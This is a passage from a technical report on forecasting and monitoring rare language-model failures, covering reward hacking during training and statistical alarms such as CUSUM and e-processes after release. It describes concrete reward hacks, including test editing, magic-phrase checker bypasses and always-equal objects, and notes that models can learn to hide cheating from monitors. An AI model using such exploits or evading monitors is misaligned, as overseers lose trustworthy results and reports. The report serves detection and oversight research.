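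| Importance sampling | Output probabilities of the model and of a proposal; model weights if steering creates the proposal | The proposal often produces the failures that make up most of the level | 500 to 1,000 labeled rollouts per prompt, plus a labeled pilot | Too low, and occasionally far too high |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Next-token probabilities of the model and of a less safe variant | The log failure rate is a straight line between the two | Several labeled batches, often about 1,000 rollouts in total | Too low if the kinds of failure change along the path, too high if most mixed rollouts already fail |
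| ALE | Next-token probabilities of two checkpoints | The slope at one point holds all the way to the target | About 1,000 labeled rollouts and 1,500 to 3,000 unlabeled ones | The same as for logit-path extrapolation |
| Splitting | The ability to copy and continue partial runs, or access to internal activity | Failures pass through stages that the developer can measure | Thousands of partial runs | Too low if failures skip the stages, either way if a fitted approximation is wrong |

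## Watching for a rise during training

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by editing the tests so that a broken program passes. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent whether or not the developer wanted it, so a cheat that begins as a rare accident can end up in most of the model's answers. Counting failures gives little warning because the count stays at or near zero for much of the rise. Importance sampling can give a figure earlier, but the figure may be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A developer could still use it to detect a rise if the error stayed roughly the same from one checkpoint to the next.

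### A trend in badly wrong estimates

EleutherAI tested this idea in 2026 with about 1,200 programming problems that it generated. Each problem had a checking program with one deliberate flaw, drawn from 26 kinds. For example, one checker skipped every test if the submitted code contained a certain phrase, and another let the submission supply its own test cases. A second, secure checker determined whether solutions that passed the flawed one were genuine. Each problem also included a hint that revealed the flaw to the model.

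Researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on solutions that cheated by exploiting 14 flaws. They saved checkpoints during training and measured how often each one exploited ten other flaws. The model hardly ever did so at first, but by the last checkpoint it cheated in 61% of attempts.

The researchers got the proposal for importance sampling from a method they called reasoning interpolation. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, to cheat on the test problems without reasoning first. When they let the donor reason before answering, it still cheated in about a third of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the plan. They copied the opening words of that reasoning, let the model under study continue from there, and weighted each resulting cheat by how likely that model was to have written the opening itself.

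The donor's reasoning still resembled the original model's because the fine-tuning had not targeted it directly. At checkpoint 1, the donor's five-word openings had an average log probability of −15.8 under the model under study. Openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request averaged −28.8, making them about 440,000 times less likely. The donor's openings also led to a cheat 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods target a single output token, and it is less clear how to apply them to a cheat that requires a whole program and a chain of reasoning.

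For reference, the researchers counted cheats directly, in 64 attempts at each problem for the first five checkpoints below and 3 for the others.

| Checkpoint | Estimated cheats per million attempts | Counted cheats per million attempts | Estimate divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 | 0.028 |
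| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 million | 350,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 million | 440,000 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 million | 610,000 | 1.8 |

(The post's own ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are ten times smaller than its estimates and counts imply.)

At checkpoint 1, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the counted rate was about 100,000 times higher, at 2.9 in 10,000. The count included only two cheats, but even the lower end of its exact interval is more than 10,000 times the estimate. The last three estimates exceed one million per million, which is impossible for a true rate. Importance sampling can produce such values when a few weights are very large.

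The researchers then tested whether the slope of the early estimates predicted which kinds of cheating would emerge. A kind counted as emerging if it exceeded 10% of attempts before training ended. They left out two kinds of flaw that a careless program can exploit by accident. Of the remaining eight, six emerged. The other two and eight cases from models fine-tuned on other data served as the ten negatives. For each of the 16 cases, they regressed the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints on the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used the slope as a score.

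The scores were graded by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 6 positives and 10 negatives, there are 60 pairs to compare.

| Signal | AUC from two checkpoints | AUC from three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates using the donor's reasoning | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Estimates using a donor from another model family (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
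| Estimates using reasoning that Claude wrote on request | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log probability of example cheats, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

This result is much better than the estimates themselves would suggest, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a method could only recognize which model had trained on cheats, and gave all eight of that model's cases the same score. It would rank that model's six positives above the other models' eight cases in all 48 comparisons, and tie in the 12 comparisons with the model's own two negatives. A tie counts as half, so its AUC would be 54/60, or 0.90. The perfect score from three checkpoints means that the two kinds of cheating that failed to emerge also ranked below the six that did, which would happen by chance one time in 28. EleutherAI's researchers considered the task too easy and two negatives too few for any confident conclusion.

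Both the estimate and the true rate rose from the first checkpoint to the last, but the estimate grew nearly 400 million-fold, while the true rate grew about 2,100-fold. Between checkpoints 1 and 6, the estimate rose about 17,000-fold, while the true rate rose tenfold. Over short stretches, even the direction was unreliable. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose by half. Some early estimates depended on a single successful cheat, and none on more than about ten, so one heavily weighted rollout could change them by orders of magnitude.

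Most of the long-run error came from a change in how the model cheated. The researchers searched the reasoning behind the counted cheats for words such as "exploit" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the cheats contained no such word, so they probably came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in cheating code. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. The donor's openings stated an intention to cheat from the start, so they rarely led to the accidental cheats that were common early in training but matched the deliberate ones that came later. The share of cheating that the method could detect therefore grew by a factor of more than 100,000 during training. Because this unknown share changed so much, it doesn't cancel when checkpoints are compared.

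The estimates may have been tracking deliberate cheating, which was rising but accounted for little of the total early on. That could be useful. Four kinds of cheating never appeared in the direct counts before checkpoint 25, but the estimates for them were already above zero: 2 in a trillion at checkpoint 1, 74 in a million at checkpoint 6 and 0.09 in a million at checkpoint 15. At checkpoint 25, the estimate was 810 in a million and the direct count was 990 in a million. No count can confirm the earlier estimates, and their thousandfold swings give little reason to trust any one of them.

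The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, because it took fewer resources and gave a more predictable rise. The post describes these examples as the 14 training exploits in one place and as the 611 test problems in another. If the second description is correct, the model was not generalizing to new kinds of cheating. Because the donor has to train on examples of a cheat, the method can't be used to watch for cheats that nobody has thought of.

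### Why growth can matter more than the starting level

Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every cheating rollout by one factor and the probability of every honest rollout by a smaller one, and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects both groups equally, so the odds of cheating, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by the ratio of the two factors. If that ratio is eᵍ, the log odds rise by g at every step. Starting from a level p₀, the log odds after t steps are

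ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + gt

Half of all rollouts cheat when the log odds reach zero. Setting the left side to zero and solving for t gives

t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / g ≈ ln(1/p₀) / g

The starting level enters only through its logarithm, but the growth rate divides the whole expression.

| Starting level | Steps to 50% if g = 0.05 | If g = 0.1 | If g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 322 | 161 | 81 |
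| 1 in a million | 276 | 138 | 69 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230 | 115 | 58 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 138 | 69 | 35 |

With g = 0.1, a failure that starts at 1 in a million takes 138 steps to reach half of all rollouts, and one that starts at 1 in 100,000 takes 115. A tenfold difference in the starting rate changes the time by only 23 steps, while halving g doubles it. A failure that starts at 1 in 1,000, a thousand times more common than the first, also takes 138 steps if it grows half as fast.

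Large errors in the level therefore have a limited effect on a forecast if the growth rate is right. EleutherAI's first estimate was too low by a factor of 100,000. At g = 0.1, it would put the 50% point at step 196, while the counted rate would put it at step 81, so the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 2.4. Getting the slope wrong by a factor of 2.4 would affect the forecast as much, and the slopes of EleutherAI's estimates were often further off than that.

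Population geneticists use the same equation for a gene that gives its carriers an advantage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, where a behavior's advantage is how many standard deviations its reward is above that of the alternatives. Behaviors with a positive advantage become more common, those with a negative advantage become rarer, and those with an advantage near zero stay at their starting frequency. Across 318 training runs, the report finds that starting frequency and advantage together predict how behaviors change. The equation also predicted, from measurements made before training, whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions.

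### How real runs depart from the formula

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides a simple check. In each 100-step run, the company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly gave extra reward for a different arbitrary word. The last column below shows the constant growth rate that would produce the observed result.

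| Rewarded word | Share of outputs at the start | Steps to 50% | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The two most common words fit the formula well, with nearly the same growth rate. At that rate, "copper" and "ocean" would have reached 50% after about 25 steps and "Tuesday" after 28, but they took far longer. Prime Intellect concludes that any word can take over, however rare, but that rarer words take longer. It attributes the delay to an early phase in which training has to find the word.

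Chance explains part of the gap. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared in only one of 640 outputs, and its true share could have been anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. But even the lowest share would imply a growth rate of only 0.10. The words' meanings may also have contributed. "Tuesday" doesn't suit a story about an ancient forest, and the model had to change its stories to fit it in. "Iron" became 20 percentage points more common in that run, although it wasn't rewarded. "Copper" fitted in easily, as in "copper-colored leaves", and little else changed.

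The formula also assumes that training acts on a cheat at every step, but reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. Each of Prime Intellect's steps used 128 rollouts. At a share of 0.16%, an average of 0.2 rollouts per step would contain "Tuesday", so about 82% of the first batches would contain none and give training no reason to favor the word.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) works out the consequences for GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every answer in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The paper analyses rare correct answers, but the mathematics is the same for rare cheats that earn full reward. In a simplified model with one prompt and two possible responses, the expected number of steps to reach any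 higher rate is at least 1/(b·p₀), where p₀ is the starting rate and b is the number of rollouts per step. With 256 rollouts per step, the average wait for the first example is about 390 steps at a starting rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 3,900 at 1 in a million.

These figures conflict with the 115 and 138 steps in the earlier calculation. Over 138 steps, a run with 256 rollouts per step produces about 35,000 rollouts, and the chance that any of them contains a one-in-a-million cheat is 3.5%. The constant-growth formula can describe a cheat this rare only if the batches are enormous or if something else makes the cheat more common, such as reinforcement of a related behavior that is common enough to appear. The rise of "iron" in Prime Intellect's run was a side effect of this kind.

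The paper also proves that the average push from GRPO shrinks in proportion to p as p becomes small. This changes the shape of the curve. If the growth rate is cp for some constant c, then

d ln p/dt = cp, so p(t) = p₀/(1 − cp₀t)

and p becomes large at about t = 1/(cp₀). A cheat that starts ten times rarer now takes ten times as long, instead of 23 steps longer. On a logarithmic graph, the curve stays nearly flat and then bends sharply upward. A developer who measured the early slope, cp₀, and assumed that it would stay constant would forecast a time of ln(1/p₀)/(cp₀). For a starting level of 1 in 100,000, that is 11.5 times too late.

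Experiments with somewhat more common cheats support the stronger dependence on level. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) trained a small model on math problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers fine-tuned 14 such patterns into the model at different frequencies, then calculated each pattern's exposure, which they define as the expected number of rewarded examples per training step. This is the number of rollouts, times the share that contains the pattern, times the share of those that the judge accepts.

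In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model came to exploit at least one pattern, where an exploit means a rise of five percentage points. The first pattern exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one that the model produced most often in only two. The time to the first exploit was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. For a pattern that the judge always accepts, starting at 4% instead of 1% would therefore cut this time to a quarter, whereas constant exponential growth would only roughly halve it.

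Without the added fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns, and no exploit appeared in 300 steps. Exposure was below 0.03 per step. In the main runs, the model collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples before each exploit. At 0.03 per step, collecting even 234 would take almost 8,000 steps, though it would take fewer if the rate grew during training.

Exposure predicted only which exploit came first. In several runs, a second exploit, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook it. Once the first exploit makes up most of each group, its reward is no longer above the group's average, and only a pattern with a higher chance of reward can still become more common.

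The growth rate also depends on details of training unrelated to the cheat. Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in short writing tasks that differed only in how the model earned its legitimate reward. The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the legitimate task was practically impossible, but after 77 when the model could steadily improve at it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and found that a model with a higher starting rate of cheating sometimes took longer to reach 50%. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem all affected the time, and repeated runs of the same recipe gave different results.

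A growth rate from one run is therefore a poor guide to another unless the developer models the differences between them. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to do this, fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the median time for cheating to reach 50% were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five actual runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5%. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because cheating never reached 50%. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 13%.

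Models with failure counts near zero at the start of training can also differ in how often they fail later. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues trained eight models on an arithmetic game in which the models could cheat by rewriting the test, and only two learned to do so. They then fine-tuned the models that had not on solved examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheats, before reinforcement learning. These models still began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate close to zero, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps. Two of them cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat.

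### Measuring a precursor instead

A developer can measure a precursor to cheating that is easier to observe, instead of counting the rare cheats themselves. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied one such precursor, which they call PRIME: the model's ability to tell that a solution is wrong, predict that a flawed test will accept it anyway, and explain why.

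Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was trained on competition programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The model could exploit the tests in three ways, for example by returning an object that claims to be equal to everything. At each checkpoint, it was shown the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the test would accept it and how the exploit worked. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of cheating solutions for which all three grades were at least 4. Since the solutions never change, the score doesn't depend on whether the model has started to cheat in its own work.

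The three abilities developed in order. By the threshold that Beigi and colleagues used, the model began to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the test's verdict at step 47 and to explain the exploit at step 103. The combined score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating began at about step 164. Cheating counted as sustained when it appeared in at least 25% of rollouts at two evaluations in a row. Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive. They report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events, but a different run may not give 40 steps of warning.

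The score is worth measuring only if it predicts later cheating better than the current rate of cheating does. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both score and current rate, then measured how often the model cheated 20 steps later.

| Rate of cheating now | Rate 20 steps later, low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group (under 5%) | 5% | 18% | 37% |
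| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| Highest group (15% to 30%) | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly cheated but had high scores later cheated more than checkpoints that already cheated in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had low scores. This is good evidence that the precursor adds information beyond the current cheating rate, though checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent tests. The group with the lowest cheating rates also includes rates of a few percent, thousands of times higher than those of the failures that are hardest to count. We don't know whether the score gives the same warning when the rate is 1 in 100,000.

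A high score doesn't always mean that cheating is about to rise. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the score measured what the model was able to do, but whether it cheated depended on the reward. When they replaced the flawed tests with complete ones at about step 180, the rate of cheating fell from 40% to 3% while the score stayed near 73%. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, cheating rose to 25% within 22 steps.

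These results also fit EleutherAI's finding that early cheats look accidental. At step 40, the model's reasoning defended 82% of the fixed cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it defended only 14% and acknowledged 74% as wrong. A monitor that searches for stated intentions to cheat would miss many of the early cases in both experiments. However, Beigi and colleagues studied only known programming exploits, and other kinds of failure might have no such precursor.

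### A procedure for a training run

Before training starts, the developer should fix the prompts, the judge, the sampling settings and the definition of a rise. The definition should be fixed because, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, two people who look at the same noisy curve may disagree about where cheating begins. The paper sets thresholds in advance for two smoothed signals and dates the onset to the first step at which both exceed their thresholds.

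The developer should also sample the starting model. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 rollouts, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs, were enough to find every pattern that could become the first exploit. If none of the 4,000 rollouts contains a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 on the failure rate. That limit is useful for a run of a few hundred steps, but not for a much longer one. If the training recipe takes a lot of compute, a few runs on a smaller model can give a first idea of how fast the failure rate grows. Deng and colleagues' ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single run of their larger model took about 49.

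At each checkpoint, the developer should record the following.

| Record | Extra cost | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the training rollouts since the last checkpoint, and the number of rollouts | Labeling only | Finds new kinds of failure early |
| Failures on the fixed set of prompts, and the number of rollouts | A few thousand rollouts, more after a warning | Gives the slope once failures are countable |
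| Score on a fixed set of known cheats, as in PRIME | A few hundred short answers | Warns of a rise before failures are countable |
| Importance-sampling estimate for each known cheat, with the number of failures behind it and the share from the largest weight | About 1,000 rollouts | Gives the direction of change for very rare failures |
| Each part of the reward separately | None | Exposes a legitimate score that stalls or drops while the total rises |

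Training prompts change from step to step, so a rise among the training rollouts may only reflect a harder batch. The fixed prompts avoid this problem. None of these signals should be part of the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to hide its cheating, which would also make the trend unreliable.

The slope should come from at least three checkpoints. Poisson regression on the failure counts gives the slope and its uncertainty. Suppose four checkpoints, 20 steps apart, produce 1, 2, 5 and 12 failures in 50,000 rollouts each. The fitted growth is 0.043 per step, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.069, and the current level is about 2.4 in 10,000. If growth stays constant, the failure will reach half of all rollouts in about 190 more steps. Across the interval for the slope, this estimate ranges from 120 to 480 steps. A tenfold error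 in the level would shift the estimate by only about 50 steps.

Even the short end of that range may be too long to wait, because growth can accelerate once failures appear in most batches. At 0.23 per step, the rate for Prime Intellect's more common words, the same model would reach that point in 36 steps, and the odds of failure would multiply a hundredfold every 20 steps. Most of the rise could therefore happen between two checkpoints 20 steps apart, so the developer should refit the slope at every checkpoint and bring the checkpoints closer together if it steepens.

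Importance-sampling estimates need a rougher test, because their standard errors can be far too small. A reasonable one is to fit a line to the logarithm of the estimates several times, leaving out a different checkpoint each time. If the slope changes sign, or if one rollout supplies most of an estimate, the developer hasn't yet established a trend. EleutherAI's pooled estimates for the first three checkpoints fail this test, because the slope is negative when the first checkpoint is left out. Even when the sign stays the same, the developer shouldn't use the size of the slope to forecast a date.

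Large direct counts are worth running mainly after one of the signals that take less compute has risen. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, 20,000 rollouts will contain no failures 98% of the time, so counting at every checkpoint would waste most of the compute. A developer who saves checkpoints can wait, then count failures at only an early checkpoint and the latest one. Waiting also reduces the number of rollouts needed, because the ratio between the two failure rates grows. If the earlier rate is 1 in 100,000 and grows exponentially at 0.04 per step, the rates at checkpoints 20 steps apart differ by a factor of 2.2, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 2.8 million rollouts. At 50 steps apart, the rates differ by a factor of 7.4, which takes about 400,000 rollouts to detect.

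Those extra 30 steps are acceptable for a harmless habit but perhaps not for a dangerous one. If the failure could do serious damage, the developer can pause training to do the counting.

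## Watching for a rise after release

A released model can stay in use for years after training ends, and a failure can become more common at any point in that time. Suppose a company has released a coding model. Every day, a monitor checks a random sample of 200,000 responses and flags an average of 2, or 1 in 100,000. The company doesn't know what share of the real failures the monitor catches.

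Running an ordinary test every day produces frequent false alarms. With a mean of 2 flags a day, the probability of 5 or more in a day is 5.3%, close to the usual 5% threshold. A company that raises the alarm on every such day will do so once in 19 days on average even if nothing changes, and it has an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, delays false alarms because each result resembles the one before. But a test with a fixed 5% threshold will still raise a false alarm eventually if the company keeps repeating it.

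*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a method for checking a language-model judge that the paper calls the standard industry practice. The method compares the judge's recent scores with human labels and repeats a 5% test whenever a new score arrives. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports the same compounding for guarantees that each have a 5% chance of failing. Over enough blocks of 100 queries, at least one failure becomes almost certain.

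A stricter daily threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the company raises the alarm only on days with 8 or more flags, a false alarm comes once in 912 days on average, but a doubling of the flag rate takes 20 days to detect. The rule is slow because it uses only the latest day's count, so a week with 5 or 6 flags every day doesn't raise the alarm.

### CUSUM: a running score for daily counts

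CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence forward from one day to the next. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The company chooses a baseline mean μ₀ and a raised mean μ₁ that it wants to detect. After a day with x flags, it calculates how much more likely that count is under μ₁ than under μ₀. With the Poisson formula, the x! cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

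x ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)

For a baseline of 2 flags a day and a target of 4, this is 0.693x − 2. The score S adds up these amounts but never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.693xₜ − 2)

At the baseline, the score loses 0.61 a day on average, so it stays near zero. If the mean doubles, it gains 0.77 a day. The floor matters because, without it, a long quiet period would build up a large negative score that a later rise would first have to cancel. The company raises the alarm when the score reaches 5. Here is one possible week after a doubling:

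| Day after the rise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 0.08 | 1.55 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 3.86 | 4.64 | 6.10 |

No single day in that week is extraordinary, but the alarm comes on the seventh.

*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves two formulas for the method's performance. With an alarm threshold of h, the mean time to a false alarm is at least eʰ days, which is 148 days for a threshold of 5. The detection delay, the time from the start of the rise to the alarm, is about h divided by the score's average daily gain after the rise. That is 5/0.77, or 6.5 days. The true average is slightly over 7 days because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. Overshooting also makes the actual mean time to a false alarm much longer than 148 days, at about two and a half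 years. This is roughly the same as for the rule of 8 flags in a day, which takes almost three times as long to detect a doubling. The same paper credits Moustakides (1986) with the proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given mean time to a false alarm, assuming that the real rise is the one the score was tuned for.

The table shows what happens to this chart when the rise has a different size. The times are approximate.

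| Flags per day | Rise | Average daily change in the score | Mean time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | −0.61 | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 | 1.25 times | −0.27 | 3 months |
| 3 | 1.5 times | +0.08 | 24 days |
| 4 | 2 times | +0.77 | 7 days |
| 6 | 3 times | +2.16 | 3 days |
| 10 | 5 times | +4.93 | under 2 days |

If the rate rises to less than 2.9 flags a day, a 44% increase, the score still drifts downward, and only a chance run of high counts can raise the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of wrongly tuned CUSUMs omit this case and that one earlier paper called the delay infinite. The delay is finite but can be very long. Tuning the score for a smaller rise helps only to a limited extent, because small rises provide little evidence per day. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a version of CUSUM that updates after every response to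 detect drops in language-model providers' accuracy. There the delay grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the drop, so a drop half as large takes four times as long to detect.

The delay in detecting a rise grows almost in proportion to the failure's rarity. If the baseline is 0.2 flags a day instead of 2, a doubling takes nearly two months to detect with the same threshold. (A lower threshold would cut that to about six weeks, with false alarms still two and a half years apart.) At 0.02 flags a day, the delay is about a year and a half. The company can shorten the delay by checking more responses, but at a flag rate of 1 in 10 million, it would have to check 20 million a day to detect a doubling in a week.

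None of these calculations uses the true rate of failures, since flags still double when failures double if the monitor misses a constant share of them. But the company does need an accurate baseline for the rate of flags. If it believes the baseline is 2 flags a day and the real figure is 2.5, false alarms will come about every three months instead of every two and a half years. A month of records isn't enough to rule out this error, because with a real baseline of 2.5, about one month in twenty would produce 60 flags or fewer, an average of 2 a day at most.

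If the number of checked responses varies from day to day, the company should subtract each day's expected number of flags instead of always subtracting 2, because otherwise a busy week will look like a rise in the failure rate.

### Failures too rare for daily counts

When weeks pass without a flag, the daily counts are almost all zeros, and it is more natural to record the gaps between flags. The gap can be in days or, better, in responses checked, which adjusts for traffic automatically. If each response has probability p of a flag, the chance that the next flag comes within g responses is

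1 − (1 − p)ᵍ ≈ 1 − e^(−pg)

If the flagged rate is 1 in 10 million, 200,000 responses a day produce a flag every 50 days on average. The gap between two flags has a 5% chance of lasting 2.6 days or less, so a developer could treat any gap that short as a warning. But the chance of such a gap rises only to 10% if the rate doubles, and to 40% if it increases tenfold. Waiting for several flags detects a rise more reliably. Four consecutive gaps take 200 days on average, with a 5% chance of taking 68 days or less. That chance rises to 29% if the rate doubles, and to over 99% if it increases tenfold.

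CUSUM works here too, with the score updated at each flag. In a chart tuned to detect a tenfold rise, each flag adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the score, which falls by 0.18 a day between flags, again never going below zero. Suppose a flag arrives after a long quiet period, another 6 days later, and a third 4 days after that. The score goes to 2.30, then 3.53, then 5.11, which is over the threshold of 5, so three flags in ten days are enough to raise the alarm. On average, this chart detects a tenfold rise in about 17 days and raises a false alarm about once in six years. A developer who tuned it for a doubling would again wait a year and a half to detect one. For failures this rare, continuous monitoring can detect large rises quickly, but small ones will go unnoticed for a long time whatever the method.

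With so few flags, a single user can also cause an alarm by sending the same request three times in an afternoon. Counting at most one flag per user in each period prevents the most obvious cases.

### E-processes: betting against the baseline

CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen, but one will eventually occur if the company keeps watching. An e-process gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes it every day on the claim that the flag rate has risen. The odds must be set so that the bettor can't expect to make money if the rate hasn't risen. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a rise.

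In the company's case, the bettor can multiply the fortune each day by 2ˣe⁻², where x is the day's number of flags. A day with 5 flags multiplies it by 4.3, and a day with none leaves 14% of it. At a baseline of 2, the average multiplier is

Σ (e⁻² 2ˣ/x!) × 2ˣe⁻² = e⁻⁴ Σ 4ˣ/x! = e⁻⁴ × e⁴ = 1

so the odds are fair. If the true rate is below 2, the average is below 1 and the bettor loses money. This solves the problem of an uncertain baseline, since the company can set the odds at a cautious upper limit and the guarantee still holds.

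The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the average fortune is at most $1, no more than one bettor in 20 can hold $20 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. This is also true of bettors who stop playing as soon as they reach $20, because no rule for stopping can make a fair game profitable. So the probability that the fortune ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20:

P(fortune ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

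The chance of a false alarm stays below 5% even if the company checks the fortune every hour, stops whenever it likes, or continues for years. In the week shown earlier, the fortune passes $20 on the fifth day. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold of 1/α is stricter than necessary when monitoring has a fixed end, so a company that will stop after 90 days could use a lower one.

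The weakness of a single bettor is that it loses money while the flag rate stays at the baseline. The logarithm of its fortune falls by 0.61 a day, so after 60 days it has about a ten-quadrillionth of a dollar. If the flag rate then doubles, the fortune takes more than seven weeks to reach $20.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy, called an e-detector. A new bettor joins every day with a fresh $1, and the company watches either the total of all the fortunes or the largest one. Watching the largest is equivalent to CUSUM, whose score is the logarithm of that fortune. This also explains the figure of 148 days. Without a rise, each bettor's expected fortune stays at $1, so the expected total after t days is t dollars, and the total takes at least 148 days on average to reach $148, which is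 e⁵. Detection is faster, but the guarantee is now about the mean time to a false alarm, as with CUSUM, and no longer about whether one ever happens.

### Tests on language models

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that developers should monitor deployed models the way factories monitor production lines, with alarms for shifts in refusals, hallucinations or unsafe responses. Researchers have tried this in several experiments, all with behaviors far more common than the failures in this report's examples.

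Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a small Qwen model as it answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step they had one answer with a correct label and 15 that another model had labeled. From step 200, they mixed in questions too hard for the model. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 when they used only the correct labels. The false alarm rate stayed below its target of 15% throughout. Better labeling models brought the alarm forward, from step 509 with the weakest one to step 450 with GPT-4.1. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release. That average includes all the good early steps, so the longer a model has worked well, the longer a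 new problem takes to show.

Li's main monitor uses e-processes to look for falling quality in a chatbot's answers, with a cheap judge scoring every answer and an expensive one scoring a sample. It raised no false alarms in any of 16 configurations, and its median delay was 327 answers when the expensive judge scored everything. The most useful finding for rare failures is that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic when the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, whereas a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic did.

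The same can happen with counts. Suppose the company's 2 flags a day come equally from ten topics, and the rate doubles in one of them. The total rises only to 2.2 a day, and the pooled CUSUM would take most of a year to raise an alarm. A separate chart for that topic, with a higher threshold to allow for running ten charts at once, would take about three months.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), Richter, He and colleagues compared a model's current answers with those of an earlier version. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saved ten checkpoints of each, and used a small neural network to place the bets on how toxic the answers were. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and the false positive rate stayed below 5%. Zhou and colleagues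 also used a language model to propose what might have changed. Their method detected a known update to a hospital's AI note-taking system faster than monitors with fixed measures did, and 30 examples from before a change were enough to control false alarms.

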